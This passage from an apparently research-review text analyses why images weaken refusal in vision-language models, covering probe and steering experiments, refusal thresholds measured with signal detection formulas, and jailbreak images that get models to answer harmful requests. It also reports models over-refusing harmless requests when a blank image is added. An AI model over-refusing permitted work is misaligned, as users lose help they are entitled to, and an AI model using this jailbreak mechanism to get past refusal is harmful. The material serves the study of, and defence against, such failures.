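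This plot again shows only two directions out of thousands. Principal component analysis picks the directions along which the points vary most, whether or not that variation relates to harm. The presence of an image probably accounts for much of the variation among the four groups, so the plot shows less of the variation due to harmfulness. Groups that overlap in the plot could still be easy to separate along a direction it omits.

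A probe can search all the directions at once. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) used probes on two early vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each with three images: a generated picture, the harmful phrase drawn as text, and a picture with the phrase below it. Their 160 harmless examples came from LLaVA's training data, with matching drawn-text versions.

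Zou and colleagues then made a text-only version of each request by replacing the image with a caption and leaving the typed part unchanged. The model being tested wrote the caption after reading the request. For example, if the request was "How do I make one of these?" with a photograph of a handgun, the text-only version would be the same question followed by something like "The image shows a black handgun on a table". They trained linear probes on four-fifths of the requests and tested them on the rest. The probes' approximate accuracies in the middle layers are shown below. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

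| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text twins | Text twins | 90 |
| Image inputs | Image inputs | 65 |
| Text twins | Image inputs | 60 |

In the last row, the probe trained on text classified about 95 per cent of the harmless image inputs as safe, but also about 70 per cent of the harmful ones. This is the most direct evidence that harmful image inputs lie on the safe side of a boundary drawn from text. Zou and colleagues call the effect "safety perception distortion". They also show it in a two-dimensional t-SNE map of layer 15, with a line between safe and unsafe text. The map adds little, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so the side of the line a distant group falls on means very little.

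The middle row matters as much as the last one, because a simple shift cannot explain it. In the invented example, harmful text averages 4, harmless text averages 0, and the boundary is at 2. If an image subtracts 3 from everything, harmful requests average 1 and harmless ones −3. A probe trained on text now classifies nearly all the harmful requests as safe, but the gap between the groups is still 4, so a new probe trained on image inputs would do as well as the old one did on text. In the experiment, a probe trained on image inputs reached only about 65 per cent. So besides any shift towards the safe side, the image inputs had lost much of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, at least in a form that a linear probe could learn from this much data.

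The probe accuracies are imprecise. The test set had only 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and the several image versions of a request are hardly independent cases, so a measured 65 per cent could easily reflect a true accuracy anywhere from the low fifties to the high seventies. The drop from 90 per cent is too large for this imprecision to explain. A bigger problem is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could partly tell them apart by style, which would inflate the 90 per cent. However, the typed words contained the same clues when images were added, so the low accuracy there is rather surprising.

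### Does a larger shift go with fewer refusals?

Zou and colleagues next compared the image-induced shift with the direction from harmful to harmless text. For the shift they used captioned requests as the text side, so with average activations $\mu$ for each group the two vectors are

$$m = \mu_{\text{harmful, image}} - \mu_{\text{harmful, text}}, \qquad s = \mu_{\text{harmless, text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful, text}}.$$

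The vector $s$ is the harm direction reversed, so a positive cosine between $m$ and $s$ means that the image moves requests towards the safe side. The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful image requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. The squared cosine is the share of the shift that lies along the safe direction, which was about half for the answered requests and less than 4 per cent for the refused ones. The cosine for the full set of harmful requests fell between those for the answered and refused requests. It was also positive for a set with blank images.

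Zou and colleagues describe this as a clear positive correlation between the cosine and the attack success rate, but it rests on four points. Two of these are the answered requests and the refused requests, so their success rates are 100 and 0 per cent by definition. The difference in cosine between these two groups is still evidence of a link, because sorting requests by outcome did not force their cosines apart. It is less clear whether a higher cosine causes the model to answer. Zhao and colleagues found that, for text, activations at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do. If this also holds with images, requests that the model is about to answer will look "safe" there whatever caused it to answer.

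A positive cosine also has a simpler source in the geometry. Both $m$ and $s$ start from the average for harmful text, which lies at one extreme of the harm direction. Almost anything that carries less evidence of harm will appear to have moved towards safety. If the image inputs lay exactly as far from the harmless text average as from the harmful one, they would favour neither side, but the cosine would still be

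$$\cos(m, s) = \frac{\lVert s \rVert}{2\,\lVert m \rVert} > 0.$$

The cosine is 0.5 when the three averages are equally far apart, so it cannot by itself distinguish a request that the model represents as safe from one whose harm merely failed to register strongly. The probe result is better evidence that the inputs are on the safe side, because it places them relative to a boundary.

Another comparison supports a link between the direction and refusal. A defensive prompt with instructions to examine the image and reject unsafe requests moved activations the opposite way, towards the harmful side, across most layers. This happened for both harmless and harmful requests, and such prompts can make models refuse both.

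### Is a caption a fair substitute for an image?

The text twins show whether the indirect wording of the image versions caused the gap in refusal, because they keep the indirect typed line. Zou and colleagues in effect ran such twins and counted refusals when they tested a defence that replaces every image with a caption. The table gives the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered without a refusal phrase, averaged over the eight categories of clear harm used in their probe experiments.

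| Source of the harm | With the image | With a caption in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 18 | 9 |
| Drawn words | 53 | 13 |
| Picture with drawn words | 53 | 19 |

With drawn words, the model answered about four times as often when given the image as when given the caption. The typed line was equally indirect in both cases, so indirect wording cannot explain most of the difference.

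Captions may also state harm that the image only suggests. If a generated picture shows a man near a parked car, a model that has read a request about breaking into cars may caption it "a man breaking into a car". The results give some reason to suspect this. LLaVA-1.5 answered 22 per cent of the direct typed questions in the same categories, but only 9 to 19 per cent of the captioned versions. A caption that only carried over the image's content would not obviously make a request easier to refuse than the plain harmful question. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from captions being more explicit than the images.

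The table also shows that LLaVA-1.5 answered fewer requests on average with generated pictures (18 per cent) than as typed questions (22 per cent). The effect varied widely by category, as pictures raised the rate for illegal activity from 10 to 25 per cent and lowered it for malware from 60 to 19 per cent. Across all 13 categories of the benchmark, MiniGPT-4 and ShareGPT4V also answered slightly fewer requests with a picture than as typed questions, and many more with drawn words. If adding any image moved requests far enough to prevent refusal, pictures should have raised the rate as well. The pictures may have moved requests less than the drawn words did, or some may have conveyed too little harm for an answer to be dangerous. Zou and colleagues pooled the three kinds of image in their probe experiments, so their accuracies do not show which explanation is right.

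More generally, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object that implicitly harmful inputs like these cannot show that a model fails to recognise harm, because the typed text is harmless. The VLSafe requests avoid both this objection and the problem with captions, since their typed words are harmful and stay the same when an image is added. But Liu and colleagues did not measure movement along a harm direction on those requests, so the studies up to early 2025 did not combine the most relevant measurement with the cleanest inputs.

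### How far do harmful image requests fall short of refusal?

A model does not necessarily start refusing at the boundary between harmful and harmless text. In the analysis that led to their training method, Zhang and colleagues found by experiment where refusal starts. They paired harmful typed requests that a model had refused with harmless ones, subtracted their activations, and used the main axis of the differences as their direction. They did this at the layer where the two kinds of text differed most, for example layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5. Because the model had refused every harmful example, the direction mixes harm with refusal.

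Zhang and colleagues then steered 20 harmless image inputs along this direction and found the smallest amount of steering that made the model refuse each one. The median of these amounts is the refusal threshold for image inputs. They repeated the procedure on text to get a separate threshold. Only the direction comes from text, although they call the boundary "text-derived". They fitted the image threshold on images because the two kinds of input needed different amounts of steering.

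To check that the direction mattered, they shifted 50 other harmless image inputs per model by the same amount along the direction, against it, or at right angles to it. The table shows the percentage that each model then refused.

| Model | Towards refusal | Away from refusal | At right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78 | 6 | 4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 68 | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92 | 0 | 0 |
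| Llama-3.2-Vision | 82 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the push towards refusal are high partly because Zhang and colleagues chose its size to make the model refuse inputs of this kind. The contrast with the other pushes is more informative. It shows that a direction learned entirely from text controls refusal when an image is present, so the image has not disabled the mechanism behind refusal. This is stronger evidence than the plots and cosines, which are only observational, although a push at right angles is an easy control to pass.

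Zhang and colleagues next counted how many harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench lay past the threshold without steering. The table gives these counts and the refusal rates from the paired test as percentages.

| Model | Typed, past threshold | Typed, refused | Image, past threshold | Image, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.89 | 41.56 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.79 | 30.35 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
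| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.56 | 82.00 | 42.59 | 49.79 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 88.99 | 76.23 | 51.85 | 49.28 |

Adding an image lowered the share of harmful requests that passed the threshold in every model. Most harmful image requests fell short of it in three of the models, though slightly more than half still passed it in Llama-3.2-Vision. The share past the threshold closely follows the refusal rate for both kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models can still refuse, but that images keep harmful requests from reaching the point where refusal is triggered.

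Only the totals agree, so this doesn't show that the model refused the same requests that passed the threshold. The agreement also depends on which refusal rates are right. In the paper's other set of rates, LLaVA-1.5 refuses 25 per cent of image requests without a defence, although none of its harmful image requests passed the threshold. LLaVA-NeXT's printed share of 0.01 per cent must be wrong whichever rates are right, because a single request out of 972 would be 0.10 per cent.

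A harmful request can fall short of the refusal threshold because the image has moved every request away from refusal, or because harmful requests no longer stand out from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues' distributions show at least some of the second effect, with harmful image requests much closer to harmless ones than harmful typed requests are. The poor probe accuracy on image inputs in Zou and colleagues' experiment agrees with this. Liu and colleagues propose something close to subtracting a constant shift while the model runs. That would restore refusal if every request had moved by the same amount, but if harmful requests no longer stand out from harmless ones, it would push both towards refusal.

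The steering experiment also used only harmless inputs. It shows that moving an input far enough along the direction causes a refusal, but not that models fail to refuse harmful image requests because those requests haven't moved far enough. To show that, researchers would need to move harmful requests back by exactly the amount the image shifted them and find that the original refusals return.

The age of the models also limits this account. All the evidence from before 2026 came from models such as LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and the original Qwen-VL, several of which refused harmful text unreliably even without images. InstructBLIP avoided a toxic reply for only 39 per cent of the captions about guns, its best result on any theme. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision refuse harmful text much more reliably, and in those two models roughly half of the harmful image requests still reached the threshold,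 compared with almost none in the LLaVA models. The drop therefore also occurs in models with stronger backbones, though it was much less complete in them. All the models in these experiments were trained on text first and adapted to images later. No one in this line of work has tested whether the same shift occurs in a model trained on images from the start.

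## Is it what the image shows, or only that an image is there?

In the VLSafe tests by Liu and colleagues, a blank white image made LLaVA-1.5 answer harmful requests almost as often as a real photograph did. Much of the shift may therefore come from the presence of an image rather than from what it shows. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already separated the two effects in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. They gave several models 750 harmful typed instructions alone, with a blank image, and with a photograph of the harmful thing named in the instruction. The table shows the attack success rates as percentages.

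| Model | Text only | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

The blank image alone produced two-thirds of the rise in LLaVA-1.5, but less than a third in MiniGPT-4. It made almost no difference to GPT-4V. The comparison included no harmless photograph, so the further rise with harmful images could come from their harmful content or from the presence of any real picture.

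Both experiments used only harmful requests, so neither shows whether an image makes a model more likely to answer any request or worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Separating these two explanations would require also testing harmless requests that the model sometimes refuses.

### Two measures from two refusal rates

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* uses 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful typed requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The harmless requests, such as a question about inventing a convincing online persona for a prank, sound risky. None of the requests mentions an image. The researchers sent each request to 17 open models, both alone and with a plain white image. Five of the models were tested with their reasoning mode on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Without the image, the settings refused between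 3.5 and 87.4 per cent of the harmless requests, so most of these rates could rise or fall when the image was added.

The analysis borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well a person detects something from how readily they report it. It assumes that every request has a score for how strongly it inclines the model to refuse, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. The separation is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The model refuses every request that scores above the refusal threshold, which is measured from the midpoint between the centres.

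Both follow from two refusal rates. If the model refuses $r$ requests out of $n$ in each set, then

$$H = \frac{r_{\text{harmful}} + 0.5}{n_{\text{harmful}} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{r_{\text{harmless}} + 0.5}{n_{\text{harmless}} + 1},$$

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The added half and one keep the rates away from exactly 0 and 1. The function $z$ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Here $d'$ is the separation and $c$ is the threshold, with a lower $c$ meaning the model refuses more. The researchers report the threshold shift as $c$ for text minus $c$ with the image, so a positive shift means the model is stricter with the image. This threshold comes from refusal rates alone, unlike the one that Zhang and colleagues located by steering activations.

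Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0 per cent of the harmless requests and 90.1 per cent of the harmful ones in plain text. These rates give $z(F) = -0.25$ and $z(H) = 1.28$, so

$$d' = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.28 - 0.25) \approx -0.52.$$

With the blank image, the model refused 74.1 and 96.8 per cent, which gives $z(F) = 0.64$ and $z(H) = 1.84$. The separation falls to about 1.20 and the threshold to −1.24, a threshold shift of about +0.73. The blank white image made the model much more likely to refuse and somewhat worse at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

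### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings (the 95 per cent interval excludes zero), making ten stricter and seven looser. The table shows eight of the 22, with refusal rates as percentages.

| Setting | Harmless refused, text → blank | Harmful refused, text → blank | Threshold shift | Change in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
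| Kimi-VL Thinking | 5.8 → 23.0 | 71.0 → 89.2 | +0.76 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 → 74.1 | 90.1 → 96.8 | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.6 | 76.9 → 92.5 | +0.69 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | 56.8 → 71.9 | 87.2 → 95.4 | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9 → 45.3 | 92.7 → 91.6 | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 → 4.2 | 48.2 → 23.8 | −0.29 | −0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 20.9 → 4.8 | 61.8 → 29.3 | −0.85 | +0.01 |
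| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9 → 3.0 | 90.7 → 71.0 | −0.95 | +0.36 |

In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly on both sets of requests, they changed in the same direction on both. LLaVA-1.5 Clean is the clearest example. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half, but its separation stayed at about 1.1, so it still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before and had become more willing to answer both kinds. A safety test with only harmful requests would have shown the fall in refusals but not the unchanged separation.

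The count of looser settings includes Pixtral-12B, but that model mainly lost separation. Its refusals of harmful requests halved, while its refusals of harmless ones hardly changed. Across all 22 settings, separation clearly fell in eight, rose in three and showed no clear change in eleven. The threshold moved further than the separation in 16 settings, even though the comparison favors separation, because $c$ averages the changes in $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ while $d'$ takes their full difference. If only one of the two rates changes, the separation moves twice as far as the threshold.

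The number of settings with a clear shift changes little when a different model judges the refusals. With Llama-3-70B as the second judge, 18 settings show a clear shift, compared with 17 under the first. The two judges agreed on 95.3 per cent of answers, and the 16 settings with a clear shift under both shifted in the same direction each time. Under a stricter statistical standard that allows for 22 comparisons, 16 of the original 17 shifts remain clear.

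Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same formulas to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation, and also found a larger and more consistent effect on the threshold than on the separation. Across 13 models, the average threshold was 0.30 with prompts that stress refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that stress answering. A blank image moved the threshold by 0.42 on average, in one direction or the other. The two studies used different models and requests, but a blank image can evidently shift the threshold at least as much as an explicit instruction about when to refuse.

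These results also bear on whether an image lowers a model's readiness to refuse by the same amount for every request or makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. Zou and colleagues' probes separated the two groups poorly in LLaVA-1.5 when the harm was in the image. When the harm was typed and the image was blank, LLaVA-1.5 Clean still separated them. The presence of an image may therefore change readiness to refuse in general, and the loss of separation may come from moving the harm out of the typed text. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different versions of LLaVA-1.5, and one measured activations while the other measured answers.

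### Photographs and filler text

To check whether the shift was specific to a blank white image, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary photograph, the same one for every request. The shifts across the 22 settings correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image. With twenty different photographs used in rotation, the correlation was 0.93. In a few settings, the shift did depend on the picture. In Kimi-VL Instruct, for instance, it fell from +0.64 with the blank image to +0.12 with the varied photographs.

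The size and number of images mattered less than their presence. In a second run covering 17 settings, making the blank image smaller or larger, or adding more blank images, never reversed the direction of a clear shift. In 11 of the 12 settings that allowed a smaller image than the standard one, the smallest image produced at least 77 per cent of the standard image's shift.

An image also makes the input longer, often by hundreds of tokens, so the researchers replaced it with neutral filler text of the same token length. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a 770-token image shifted the threshold by +0.74, while filler of the same length shifted it by −0.01. In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear image shift in this run, filler moved the threshold far less than the image did or in the opposite direction. In the other four, filler moved it about as far as the image or further. Gemma-3-12B, for example, shifted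 by +0.65 with an image and +0.85 with filler, so its result may have little to do with vision.

All the photographs showed everyday scenes unrelated to the requests, so the correlations show only that an irrelevant picture acts much like a blank one. The earlier figures from *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* suggest that a harmful or relevant picture would have a further effect.

### Model size and safety training

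Within the Qwen3-VL family, four ordinary models of different sizes can be compared with each other and with a version of the 8B model trained to reason before it answers.

| Qwen3-VL model | Harmless refused, text → blank (%) | Harmful refused, text → blank (%) | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 40.0 → 74.1 | 90.1 → 96.8 | +0.73 |
| 4B | 46.9 → 61.3 | 94.0 → 97.6 | +0.38 |
| 8B | 50.3 → 77.6 | 96.9 → 98.5 | +0.52 |
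| 32B | 40.6 → 42.5 | 97.1 → 97.9 | +0.09 |
| 8B Thinking | 50.8 → 27.8 | 97.5 → 93.4 | −0.54 |

The largest model shifted least, but the shift does not shrink steadily with size, since the 8B model shifted more than the 4B. The 32B model's small shift is also the one that fails the stricter statistical standard, and filler text of a fixed length shifted that model four times as far as the image did. Training seems to matter more than size, since the two 8B models refused almost the same share of harmless requests in plain text, but the blank image shifted them in opposite directions.

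The researchers do not explain why a given model becomes stricter or looser. One likely influence is the kind of answer paired with images in the model's safety training. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, trained two models on VLGuard, a set of image requests in which most of the answers to unsafe examples are short refusals. Adding a white image to safe instructions then raised refusals from 17.6 to 42.2 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 38.0 to 48.7 per cent in InternVL2.5-8B. When a related photograph replaced the white image, Qwen2-VL-7B refused less often, at 32.6 per cent.

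The two LLaVA-1.5 models fit this explanation. With a blank image, the Mixed version, whose training included VLGuard examples, became stricter, and the Clean version became looser. A model that has mostly seen short refusals next to images could learn to treat any image as a reason for caution. One that learned about images only from descriptions and helpful answers could learn to treat any image as a reason to comply. Nobody has tested this across the other models, whose safety training data are mostly not public.

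### Does refusal depend mainly on the typed request?

The blank-image results conflict with a conclusion published in August 2026. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for the individual neurons behind refusal. They also varied the image and the typed request independently in ten open models, and concluded that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". The blank-image study quotes this sentence and calls it incorrect.

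The quotation omits a qualification. The original sentence applies to 472 harmful requests, which Li, Zhang and colleagues chose from 992 candidates because at least eight of the ten models refused them as plain text. The harmless requests in that comparison came from a pool that models answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Both groups are therefore far from the refusal threshold, so a moderate shift in it changes few answers. A threshold shift of +0.73 would raise a refusal rate of 50 per cent to 77 per cent, but would raise a rate of 97 per cent only to 99.5 per cent.

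Li, Zhang and colleagues' figures show such shifts. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6 to 95.6 per cent on harmful requests and from 6.1 to 15.3 per cent on harmless ones. By the formulas above, these rates give a threshold shift of about +0.58 and almost no change in separation. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose only from 97.0 to 98.5 per cent on harmful requests and from 2.0 to 5.3 per cent on harmless ones, but this still implies a shift of about +0.36. The two studies agree on the direction of the shift for both models, and roughly on its size. They disagree about InternVL3.5-8B, whose threshold barely moved on the 472 requests but became looser on the OR-Bench requests.

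The word "primarily" is still defensible. Replacing a plainly harmful request with a plainly harmless one cut refusals from above 90 per cent to below 5 per cent in most of the ten models, and no image had nearly as large an effect. Even on the OR-Bench requests, the gap in refusals between harmful and harmless text was larger in all 22 settings than the biggest change the blank image made. The two were closest for LLaVA-1.5 Clean, where the gap was 41 points and the blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests by 32.5 points.

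The image still affects whether a model refuses. OR-Bench's harmless requests are ones that text models tend to refuse, and an irrelevant picture can often decide the outcome for requests near the refusal threshold. Choosing such requests exaggerates the effect an ordinary user would notice, just as the choice of the 472 hides it. On the plainly harmless requests, a blank image raised refusals by about 9 points in Qwen3-VL-2B and by less than 4 in each of the other nine models.

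One result on those plain requests does not fit the claim that any image acts like a blank one. An unrelated harmless photograph raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals to 37.1 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for the blank image, and Gemma-4-31B's to 19.2 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent. Perhaps the models sometimes replied that the photograph had nothing to do with the question and the judge counted those replies as refusals, but neither study settles this.

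### Where the image takes effect

In 19 of the 22 settings, the researchers placed the image after the typed request. Because attention draws only on earlier positions, the image cannot change the activations at the words of the request at any layer. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these 19 settings, so in those 14 the image must act at its own positions, at the formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the answer, or in the answer itself. In text models, Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, and Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety decisions rely heavily on the formatting tokens there.

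Next, the researchers left the image in the input of five models but prevented every later position from attending to it. The table gives refusal rates, based on 100 requests for Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL and on more than 650 for the others.

| Model and requests | Text only (%) | Blank image (%) | Image blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
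| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking moved refusals back towards the text-only rate in all five models, although the change in Kimi-VL is too small to be sure of with 100 requests. MiMo-VL overshot the text-only rate by about 10 points on harmless requests. The image could no longer influence the answer, so the overshoot must come from the blocking itself or from the later tokens being further along in the input. The same causes might explain some of the recovery in the other models. For the two LLaVA models, which receive the image before the request, the test also cannot show whether the image changed how the model read the request or only the final decision.

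The third test used the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues had identified in text models. The researchers computed this direction for each of the five models and measured how far each request lay along it at the last position of the input. They then used text-only requests to fit the relation between this measure and refusal, and used that fit to predict the blank image's effect on harmless requests.

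The measure predicted that refusals would rise by 15 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, and they rose by 28. In LLaVA-1.5 Clean, it predicted a fall of 13 points, and the actual fall was 17. The predicted change in MiMo-VL had the right sign but was about twice the actual size. In the other two models, the measure predicted almost no change, but refusals rose by 19 and 15 points. The image may affect refusal in those models through other directions, or only once the answer has begun.

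The last test changed the activations, in Qwen3-VL-8B only. The researchers averaged the shift the image caused at the last input position in layer 18 of 36, then added it to text-only requests or subtracted it from requests with the image. Of 100 harmless requests, the model refused 44 as text and 81 with the blank image. Adding the shift to the text requests raised refusals to 65, and subtracting it from the image requests lowered them to 64. Adding or subtracting random vectors of the same size instead gave 39 and 79 refusals. About half of the image's effect therefore passes through one average vector at a single position. The model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests with or without the image, so there was no difference in refusals to test.

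The researchers make no claim about whether the image changes the model's judgement of harm. They measured refusals and a refusal signal, but not a harm direction. An image that follows the request cannot alter the activation at the request's last word, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness encoded in text models. But a model might assess the request again at later positions, and these tests would not detect that.

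### A shared direction for harmless and harmful images

If much of the effect comes from an image being present, harmless and harmful images should push activations in similar directions. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (July 2026) tested this in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* while comparing ways to correct the shift. They ran requests from four safety benchmarks through five models as text alone, with a benign image, and with a jailbreak image from a collection designed to get past refusal. At three layers in each model, they separately averaged the shifts caused by benign images and those caused by jailbreak images.

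The two average shifts had a cosine between 0.75 and 0.99 in all 15 combinations of model and layer. As with Zou and colleagues' cosine, the shared starting point alone could give 0.5, but the measured values are well above that, so benign and jailbreak images shift the activations in largely the same direction. That direction is not universal across models, however. Yin and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Pixtral-12B, whose activations have the same number of coordinates, and found that the two models' average shifts were nearly perpendicular.

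The shared direction also affects whether a model refuses harmful requests, which the add-and-remove test on Qwen3-VL-8B could not show. Yin and colleagues took 63 requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused as text. When the requests came with jailbreak images, the model refused 16 per cent of them. Subtracting the average direction of the benign-image shift at layer 16 raised this to 62 per cent, while random directions of the same size left it at 16. A correction learned entirely from harmless pictures therefore restored more than half of the refusals that the jailbreak images had removed. These percentages count an answer as a refusal if its first words include a stock refusal phrase. When another language model judged the answers, the average gain across all 15 combinations was 8 points instead of 41, because the judge counted many more of the uncorrected answers as refusals.

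The audit tested only requests that the model refused as text, so adding an image could only reduce refusals. It could not have detected whether an image makes any of the five models stricter on borderline requests.

Yin and colleagues conclude that jailbreak images differ from benign ones in how far they push the activations, not in the direction of the push. Jailbreak images pushed further at the layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B that they studied most closely, but their appendix gives much weaker support for the general claim. A request's position along the shared direction distinguished the two kinds of image with an average AUC of only 0.66, and did worse than guessing in two of the 15 combinations. Probes that used the whole activation averaged 0.988, and scored almost the same when the shared direction was removed first. Most of what distinguishes a jailbreak image from a benign one must therefore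 lie outside the shared direction. The probes could be detecting the words drawn in many jailbreak images rather than harmfulness.

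## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and fail to refuse?

When a model answers a harmful request because an image comes with it, the model may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised the harm as usual but not refused. Zou and colleagues' probes classified most harmful image inputs as safe, which suggests that the model misses the harm. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the model recognises the harm and still fails to refuse. The two explanations predict different results for requests that the model answers.

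| Test | If the model misses the harm | If it registers the harm but does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the harm direction | Close to harmless requests | Close to refused harmful requests |
| Asking the model whether the request is harmful | It says no | It says yes |
| Wording of the harmful answer | No sign of concern | Sometimes a warning |

Steering a model towards refusal cannot show whether it missed the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. Arditi and colleagues used steering to make models refuse even harmless requests, so a refusal restored this way does not show that the model had recognised any harm.

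### Keeping the harm in the typed text

Wei and colleagues object to tests in which only the image carries the harm. Such tests usually reword the request, so "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" becomes "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" beside a picture of hacking. If the model answers, the cause may be the new wording rather than the image. The picture may also fail to convey the harm. Fraud, unlike a bomb, is hard to recognise in a picture, and a model that cannot tell what "this activity" refers to has no harm to recognise.

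They therefore kept the harm in the typed text. Their 7,290 harmful inputs come from MM-SafetyBench and HADES, a set of 750 requests from *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. Each request appears three times, with a generated picture of its subject, with an image of its harmful keywords, and with both. For comparison, they took 3,000 harmless image questions from LLaVA's training data. They ran all the inputs through LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, and sorted the harmful ones by whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer.

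In a principal component analysis of the last-position activations, the first component separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated refused harmful inputs from answered ones. Linear probes trained to tell these three groups apart were almost perfect in the middle and deep layers. The answered harmful inputs formed their own group. If the models had missed the harm, these inputs should have been mixed in with the harmless ones.

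### Does the first component track harm?

The first component may track something other than harm, because the harmless inputs came from a different source than the harmful ones. LLaVA's training questions are mostly ordinary ones about photographs, while the harmful inputs combine instructions with generated pictures or drawn keywords. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious text prompts learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Simple methods based on short word sequences did about as well as the probes. A fairer comparison would use harmless versions of the same requests with the same kinds of image, as Ren and colleagues did when they replaced the bomb with a cake.

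The gap in activations between refused and answered inputs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because activations at the last position tend to group by what the model is about to do. Refused and answered inputs should therefore separate whether the model misses the harm or sees it and fails to refuse.

A more basic limit is that the harm was in the typed text. The model can read that text with or without an image, so it would be surprising if its activations held no trace of the harm. The result is evidence against the idea that adding any image stops a model from recognizing harm, and it agrees with the unchanged separation of LLaVA-1.5 Clean in the blank-image tests. But it provides little evidence about requests whose harm is only in the picture.

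### The jailbreak-related shift

Wei and colleagues call an answered harmful request a jailbreak. To measure how far an image moves a request towards that outcome, they averaged the activations of answered and refused harmful inputs at each layer and took the direction between them:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \Delta(x) \cdot d, \qquad \tilde{s}(x) = \frac{s(x)}{\lVert \Delta(x) \rVert}.$$

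The jailbreak direction $d$ is a unit vector that points opposite to a refusal direction and is computed only from harmful requests. Both groups include images, so subtracting one group from the other should largely cancel the effect of an image being present. The jailbreak-related shift $s(x)$ is the part of the image-induced shift $\Delta(x)$ that lies along $d$, and $\tilde{s}(x)$ is the cosine between $\Delta(x)$ and $d$.

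This cosine was usually above 0.3 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. At a cosine of 0.3, the jailbreak direction accounts for 9 per cent of the shift's squared length, so most of the shift caused by an image is in other directions. The jailbreak direction was fairly stable. Wei and colleagues computed it for LLaVA-1.5-7B from three collections of requests, with three types of image each, and every pair of the nine resulting directions had a cosine above 0.7.

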